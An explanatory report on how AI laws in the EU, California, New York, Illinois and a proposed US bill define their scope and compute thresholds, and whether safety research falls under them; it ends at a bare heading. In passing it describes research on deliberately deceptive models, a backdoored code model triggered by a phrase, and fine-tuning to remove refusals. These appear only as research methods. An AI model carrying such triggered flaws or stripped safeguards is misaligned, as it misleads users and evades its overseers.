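# How AI laws define what they regulate, and whether they cover safety research

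## What a scope clause does, and what safety research involves

Laws written specifically for artificial intelligence are recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California enacted the first American statute on the most advanced models in September 2025, New York followed that December, and Illinois in July 2026. Each of these laws imposes duties on only some of the people who build or supply AI. The provisions that determine whom and what a law covers are its scope clause. Definitions at the front of the law usually set most of the scope, and a few exceptions further back set the rest. Conduct within that scope is covered activity.

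The scope of an AI law matters even to people with no product to sell. Safety research, meaning work to understand, test or reduce the risks of AI models, uses the same models and chips as commercial development, and many of the same techniques. Researchers have to run a model to test whether it will help build a weapon, and they may have to make a deceptive model to study how one behaves. A definition applies to whatever fits its wording, so a drafter thinking only of large companies can regulate or exempt a four-person laboratory without intending to.

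### The parts of a scope clause

Every scope clause has an object, the kind of thing the law regulates. In AI law the object is either a model, meaning the trained network itself, or a system, meaning the finished product built around a model. The EU AI Act covers both. The three American states regulate only the "frontier model". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines this as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The name officials use for the technology doesn't affect the legal definition. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for AI, but it left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted that November.

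A law must also specify who bears its duties. In California, this is the "frontier developer", who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and has further duties. Charitable status does not exempt a developer in New York or Illinois, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define "person" to include any "nongovernmental organization".

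A law has to specify which actions trigger its duties. Under the state laws, a developer must provide a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party. The EU's main triggers are placing on the market (first supply in the Union) and putting into service (supply for first use, or a provider's own use). Several legislatures have also attached duties to training or to internal use.

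A scope clause can also limit a law by territory. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". California's has no such limit, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster, concludes that California's may therefore apply to developers elsewhere. Finally, exemptions exclude people or acts that the other parts of the clause would cover. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research. Other exemptions are written into definitions. In all three states, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it.

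An invented law shows how much each part matters. Suppose a state enacts a one-sentence law: "Anyone who trains or alters a large model in this state must first file a safety report." A nonprofit institute in the state has six researchers and no products. It downloads a large model with public weights, trains it further to lie about its own mistakes, and studies the result on its own machines. The institute has altered a large model in the state, so it must file.

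Changing a single part of the clause can change who must file and when. If the object becomes "a large system that makes decisions about people", the institute is no longer covered, because its lying model makes no decisions about people. If the person becomes "any company with revenue above $500 million", the institute is again not covered, but the safety team at a big AI company running the same experiment is. If the act becomes "releases", neither the institute nor the company has to file until it posts the altered model for others to check. If "in this state" is removed, the institute's collaborators abroad, who are altering their own copy, must file as well. If universities are exempt, the institute's co-author on campus doesn't have to file, but the institute still does, even though it is doing the other half of the same experiment.

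By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a person can tell before training begins that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider could verify the answer. Knowing in advance probably matters most to small safety groups, since they are unlikely to have a lawyer on staff.

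Summaries of these laws can be wrong, so they are a poor substitute for the enacted text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, describes New York's law as having a $100 million test of compute costs and a casualty threshold of 100 people. The amended New York text has no cost test, and its casualty threshold is 50, the same as California's.

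### What safety researchers physically do

Most safety research begins with running a model. In red-teaming, the researcher acts as an adversary, trying prompts until the model does something it should not. In evaluation, the researcher gives the model a fixed set of tasks, scores the results by a set rule, and repeats the tasks enough times to compare models or safeguards. Much of this work needs only a paying customer's access. In legal terms, it is "use" or "operation" of a model.

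Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, requires more access than an ordinary chat window gives. Researchers work with the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes a particular input. A researcher might record activations, look for a pattern that accompanies false answers, and then change those values mid-run to see whether the answer changes too. To do this, the researcher needs either a copy of the weights or access inside the developer's own systems. Security rules and export rules may both apply to copying weights from one party to another.

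Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Safety researchers use it to remove a model's refusals and get a sense of what a malicious user could obtain from the model by doing the same. They also use it to test safeguards. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, so the researcher has modified a model and, depending on the definition, may also have developed one.

Some teams deliberately train flawed models. For example, a team might train a small model to write sound code unless a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then apply standard safety training and test whether the flaw remains. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the flies and mice used in laboratories. A law with a high compute threshold will not cover the small ones, but a law that defined its scope by dangerous behaviour would cover model organisms first, because they are built to behave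 dangerously.

Outside testers also work on models before release, which raises a legal question for the developer as well as the tester, because the developer has made the model available to a third party. A large developer in California must publish its transparency report no later than deployment, and the report must cover the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Without the exception for evaluation, giving testers access could count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish a report on the testing by the time the testing began.

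Researchers then publish their work so that others can repeat the experiment. They usually release a paper and some code, sometimes the prompts that defeated a safeguard, and occasionally the altered weights. Posting weights makes a model available to anyone, which is hard to distinguish from a commercial launch based only on the wording of a release trigger.

### Six instruments compared

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as one regulatory template, with California's definitions and thresholds largely carried over into the other two. California's law is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's law moved closer to California's on March 27, 2026, when New York's governor signed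 an amendment negotiated with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Among other changes, the amendment gave New York the same revenue test for large developers.

In Europe, the deadlines have changed more than the rules themselves. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as hiring and border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that separate transparency duties kept their date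 of 2 August 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four colleagues, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the US Congress on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees that day and nothing after. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors want it to displace the three state laws, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names as targets of the clause on state law. The Export Administration Regulations are much older than the rest and cover a wider subject, the movement of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge out of the United States or to foreign recipients.

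| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Object | Regulated person | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024. General-purpose model duties apply since August 2025; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | AI systems and general-purpose AI models | Mainly providers; also deployers, importers and distributors | Document and assess before supply, most strictly for high-risk systems; some practices banned |
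| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier models | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | As in California, with universities exempt for academic research | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement |
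| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Frontier models | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, not enacted | Frontier models in interstate or foreign commerce | Frontier developers in three tiers; licensed assessors | Publish, report, register and undergo audits; obey emergency orders |
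| US Export Administration Regulations | In force | Controlled goods, software and technology | Anyone who exports or transfers them, or releases technology to a foreign national in the US | Obtain a licence where the rules call for one |

### Publishing a report and asking permission

The last column matters as much as the definitions. Under a disclosure regime, a covered person may do the work but must publish a document about it or report incidents. Under a permission regime, the work is unlawful until an official approves it. The state laws are mostly disclosure regimes, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends that choice, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

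A licensing law burdens safety researchers much more than a disclosure law does. A researcher planning a two-week experiment has time to fill in a form, but not to wait three months for permission that may be refused. If a loosely worded definition covers the researcher by accident, complying with a disclosure law takes some time and some legal fees, whereas a licensing law can end the project. Drafters who replace disclosure with licensing but keep the old definitions therefore change the law's effect far more than the text suggests.

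A statute can be worded like a licence but work in practice as a register. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement, and Illinois has a matching rule. The New York statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the section on filing does not allow the office that receives it to turn a developer away because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. To turn this register into a licence, a legislature would need to add only a power of refusal.

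Disclosure requirements can also be more restrictive than they first appear. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to do so. The framework must address how to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by insiders. If a developer promises strict limits on who may access the weights, it is legally bound to apply them to its own interpretability team and to any outside researchers it might want to let in.

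Under a US House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), most duties are to publish and report, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to "particular purposes or uses", so the Secretary could stop commercial work and let safety testing continue, or stop both. The bill would also require assessors to be licensed. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, and nobody could act as one without the Commerce Department's approval.

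High-risk systems under the EU AI Act fall in between. Before supplying a system, the provider has to show that it meets the requirements, either through its own assessment or through an outside body, depending on the case. For a researcher who never supplies a system, this is much less of a concern than a rule that applies to training.

Most exports need no licence, but when export controls require one, the exporter must get this permission first. The rules apply regardless of the exporter's revenue, and even explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as a "deemed export". A small laboratory with international staff can therefore fall below every threshold in the state laws and still face the strictest kind of duty in the table.

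## Compute thresholds and how training compute is counted

Most model thresholds in AI law are based on how much arithmetic it takes to train the model. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a neural network takes an enormous number of them.

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers rarely count the operations one by one. For an ordinary language model, a short formula comes close enough:

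C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights), and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, N is the number in use.

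For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^22. The table has two more examples. All three are about the size of models in Meta's Llama family.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
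| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two models are nearly the same size, but the second took more than eight times the compute because it was trained on far more text. The largest would have had to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

The lowest of the three thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The AI Act itself sets the next threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic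 risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 FLOP, as does the proposed FRONTIER Act.

The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. One of their examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that training achieves half that speed. At that rate, a single server with eight H100s would take almost ten months to reach 10^23 operations, and 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight months to reach 10^26. A university group could conceivably reach the lowest threshold but is very unlikely to reach the highest.

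The Commission had university groups in mind when it settled on a threshold of 10^23. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Several of the models it had used as reference points fell below 10^23, but academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them purely for research. The Commission decided that these models were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope" and raised the threshold tenfold. This excluded such research models without an explicit exemption, but only as long as they stay below 10^23.

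One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the 10^23 FLOP threshold, while another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks well. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table is therefore probably, but not certainly, outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

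### What goes into the total

Under the guidelines, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the lower European threshold, 10^23. For the higher one, 10^25, the developer must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and some data preparation.

The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, counts towards the 10^25 threshold if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes data that the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, since a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public text.

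The European Commission does not count compute spent on "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities", and gives evaluation and red-teaming as examples. Excluding them changes the total very little. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so testing the 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would use about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one part in 40,000 of its training compute. The exclusion is probably useful mainly because it assures developers that more testing will not push a model over a legal threshold.

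The word "purely" limits the exclusion. Suppose a red team uses a model to write thousands of attacks, and the developer then trains the model on the transcripts to teach it to refuse. That training counts because it updates parameters, and the guidelines contain no deduction for training that makes a model safer. Under the Commission's rule for synthetic data, the compute used to write the attacks seems to count as well.

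The count excludes failed experiments with synthetic data, exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers may choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true figure is slightly above 10^25.

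The American texts are much shorter. California's statute, which AGORA archives, adds together the compute from the original training and from later changes to the model, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill, has almost the same clause, with "substantial modification" in place of "material modifications". Both count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

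Neither text mentions evaluation. Testing a model isn't ordinarily considered training, so evaluation compute probably doesn't count, as in Europe, but a developer has to infer this. It is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, because generating data is not obviously part of the "original training run" and is not a modification of a model. Two developers with identical projects could reach different totals in good faith. The American clause also leaves unclear whether someone who fine-tunes another company's model must count the compute already spent on it. The Commission covers that case with a separate one-third rule.

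### Interpretability tools and the count

Interpretability research can use a lot of compute. Gemma Scope, which Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features, many of which a person can interpret. The project used over a fifth of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A fifth of that is about 6 × 10^22, which is more than half of the Commission's threshold of 10^23.

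A larger project like Gemma Scope could use more than 10^23 FLOP in total without producing a covered model, because the thresholds apply to each model separately. Gemma Scope's total averages less than 2 × 10^20 FLOP for each of its 400 autoencoders. An autoencoder takes in activations and returns an approximation of them. It can't generate text or images, so it doesn't meet the Commission's criterion at any size. It also isn't "designed for generality of output", as California's definition requires.

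Some newer interpretability tools are harder to classify because they are themselves language models, fine-tuned from existing ones to describe another model's activations in words. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model in the table on 10 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of its original training compute. That is far below any threshold if the law counts only the researcher's own compute. If the law also counts the original developer's, the tool's total is slightly higher than the original model's.

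### How many models pass each line

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the number must be considerably higher now. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals).

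The leading models are now trained with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The European presumption therefore starts at about a hundredth of that compute, and the American definition at about a tenth. A fixed threshold covers more models each year. This affects even safety researchers who never train a large model, because more of the open-weight models they download and modify will be above the threshold.

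Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' training runs, which are often secret.

### Whether compute is a good proxy

The best argument for using compute as a threshold is that developers know the figure early. Large training runs need planning, and whoever pays for the chips knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The AI Act relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations, which can be before training ends. The guidelines also expect an estimate before the main run begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. Compute also does well on California's criteria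 for revising its definitions.

Few defenders of compute thresholds think compute measures danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using other tests to decide what happens next. For most of its requirements, California combines its compute threshold with a revenue test to spare smaller companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

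Critics object that the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at first would take about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later, well below the American threshold.

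Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, weakens the link further. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model in the table generates a trillion tokens of private training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23. The guidelines leave out the 3.8 × 10^25 used to train the large model, so the small model stays far below 10^25, although much of what it can do came from a model above that threshold.

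A model can also get better results by using more compute on each problem, for example by writing out pages of reasoning or making fifty attempts and keeping the best. Neither the European nor the American total includes this inference-time compute when it is used after release. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in capability, depending on how much compute their users run them with.

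More efficient methods also help the largest developers, so the first model with a new dangerous ability will probably still come from a company above the compute threshold. Models below the threshold will gain that ability later, when regulators have had some warning. This is a good defence of a law that mainly requires reports and safety plans. It is a much weaker defence of a law meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, because a small model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous if it arrives later. Training-compute thresholds capture part of the effect of inference-time compute, because models usually learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which counts as training, but they miss the rest.

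In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider above it can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the provider bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't support this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. Since the most advanced models are trained with around 10^27 FLOP, a provider whose model took 2 × 10^25 should have a decent case.

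California's statute has no such adjustment in either direction. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation.

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), a set of proposals for governments, accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Compute is a crude measure of risk, but a compute threshold makes it easy for most safety researchers to tell that the law doesn't apply to them. A small laboratory can tell from its hardware bill that it is nowhere near 10^26 operations. Under a capability threshold, it might have to test a model for dangerous abilities just to find out whether the law applied.

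### Who may move the line

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It can change the 10^23 criterion more easily, by revising its own guidelines. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. The department must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the statute's purposes.

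SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have given officials more power over the threshold. Its initial threshold was 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs. In the version that a California State Assembly analysis describes, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the compute figure from 2027. The $100 million test would have remained, so the division could not have extended the bill to models with lower compute costs.

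The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, change the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but only upwards. The official would have to review the figure at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The bill tells the official to choose the level that best captures the models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. If dangerous abilities became cheaper to train, the official could do only the second half of that job, and Congress would have to do the first. Small laboratories would gain some security from this, because no regulator could lower the line to reach them. (The clause refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", which doesn't exist. The definitions in that section have numbers, and the twelfth is "frontier model",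 so the intention is clear enough.)

The level of the threshold became a subject of public argument in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's framework had proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

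David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 figure. He wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reported that on November 30 he also argued that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb than well-funded laboratories would.

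Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Whether small firms would bear the costs depends on the second test, which is financial. Under the framework as published, a start-up that trained a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations until its AI revenue or research spending passed the financial threshold. A nonprofit safety institute would almost certainly never reach it. The word "eventually" is still partly justified, because companies grow and $1 billion buys less of a lead in AI every year. The framework adjusts only the revenue figure for inflation and leaves other changes to a yearly review by a government agency.

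President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a threshold based on cyber capabilities instead of compute. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from the classified process.

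That definition has little effect for now, because the order only sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order says it can't be read as creating a mandatory licence. A developer who wants to know whether a model is covered has to ask the government. If Congress used the same definition in a binding law, a researcher who fine-tuned a model to find software flaws would have no public figure to check the model against.

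## Who counts as the developer when a model is modified

Most safety researchers start with a large model that a company has already trained, usually one with public weights, and fine-tune it to add a flaw, remove a safeguard or test a defence. The company is the model's developer, but the researcher may become one too and take on a developer's legal duties. European officials have published a numerical test for when this happens, while the American statutes contain a clause that lawyers could read in two opposite ways.

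### Europe's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person who fine-tunes it becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in its guidelines, which define a "downstream modifier" as someone who modifies a model and is neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

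The 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23. By the 6ND formula, fine-tuning all 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text for a safety experiment, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8, or about 4.8 × 10^18 operations. This is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. A researcher would need 5 trillion tokens to reach it, a third of the 15 trillion in the original training run. For a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the rule amounts to comparing the amount of text used for fine-tuning with the amount used for the original training. The Commission wanted this result because a fixed threshold would have treated modifiers of large and small models differently.

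If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the legal threshold for that kind of model. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. This is usually lower than a limit based on the original's actual compute, because most covered models took more compute than the threshold. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it is about a seventh as high, but the researcher's experiment would still have to be almost 7,000 times larger to reach it.

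A modifier who becomes a provider usually has fairly light duties. The technical documentation need only describe the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the new data. A modifier based outside the Union must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*.

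Many researchers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's API. They upload examples, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may matter in deciding who modified the model, so these researchers could reasonably argue that the company modified it.

Compute is a poor indicator of how much some of safety researchers' changes affect a model's risks. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals could alter its risks more than training it on a trillion extra tokens of ordinary text. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat someone who released a systemic-risk model with its safeguards removed as the provider, however little compute the change took. This seems unlikely because the FAQ presents the one-third figure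 as the test itself. A researcher who never supplies the model to anyone is less likely to count as a provider, because a provider must also place the model on the market.

A separate rule applies to AI systems, and it has no compute test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a person who modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk may become its new provider. A team that adapted a chatbot to rank real job applicants would have to consider this rule even if it had done no training.

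### Two readings of the American clause

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, counts compute from the original training run and from any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a safety institute downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^21. The institute has added less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, and it is unclear whether it is now a frontier developer.

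The argument that the institute counts as a developer starts with the definition of a frontier model, which depends on how much compute went into the model and doesn't specify who supplied it. The total "shall include computing for the original training run", and "preceding foundation model" naturally describes a model that somebody else made. On this reading, the total for the institute's version is slightly above 1.2 × 10^26, and because fine-tuning is a form of training, the institute "has trained" a frontier model. Courts must also construe the statute liberally to achieve its purposes, and a court might want to stop companies from escaping the law by buying a nearly finished model and completing it themselves.

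The opposite reading relies on the second half of the definition of a frontier developer, which most summaries omit. Besides having trained a frontier model, the developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to meet the threshold. The institute used 10^21 operations, and somebody else used the rest. If inherited compute were enough, anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet this requirement, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant.

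On this second reading, the modification clause still has a purpose. Without it, a company could split its own training into a first run of 8 × 10^25 operations and a "fine-tuning" run of 4 × 10^25, then argue that neither run reached the threshold.

The second reading is better. Supporters of inheritance could reply that the developer's compute has to meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the cumulative count. That is a fair point about the drafting, but it is a stretch to say that the institute "used" computing power that another company consumed before the institute downloaded the model.

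The legislative history also supports this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A small institute lacks that access. The legislature's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the statute directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

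Official guidance is less help, since the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* repeats the clause in the statute's own words. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describe a cumulative total, which is consistent with either reading. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was pending, states without qualification that those who fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. In a comment on the post, a reader quoted the modification clause and asked why the original training run wouldn't count.

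New York largely copied California's definitions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. That list doesn't mention fine-tuning. But the firm advises each company to check whether "its current training" exceeds the threshold, which suggests that only the company's own compute counts.

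The same post raised the concern that the original developer might have to report on changes made by strangers who had downloaded its weights, because California requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This seems unlikely under the enacted text, because the report is due when a frontier developer deploys the modified version, and here the stranger deploys it. The post proposed a sentence excluding unaffiliated modifiers, which would have removed the doubt.

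The narrower reading leaves a more serious gap, because a frontier model could have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a second, unrelated company continues training it with 5 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26, so nobody would owe the law's duties for it. In Europe, the second company would be a provider because it used more than a third of the original compute.

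New York's Department of Financial Services could clarify by regulation who counts as the developer of a modified model, because the amended law lets it adopt rules as needed. California gave no agency a comparable power over its definitions.

The federal FRONTIER Act could make the problem worse. The US House text defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the specifications, and it lacks California's words about what "the person has used". The bill also counts compute used for any "substantial modification", but defines that term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, and would have to work around this mismatch.

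### Whether open-weight models are large enough

The doubt about inheritance matters in practice only if researchers can download a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the American threshold. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model used only 3.8 × 10^25. The leading models now take around 10^27 operations to train, so an open-weight model above the threshold is plausible. It is hard to confirm that one exists, because the 6ND formula requires the number of training tokens, which some developers don't publish, and compute spent on reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate from outside.

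Under the inheritance reading, even a careful institute could become a frontier developer without any way of knowing it. The institute can't tell from a model's weights how much compute was used to produce them, and neither California's statute nor the federal bill has a fallback like the Commission's. The narrower reading avoids this problem because the institute only has to check how much compute it used itself.

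### Earlier attempts to draw the line

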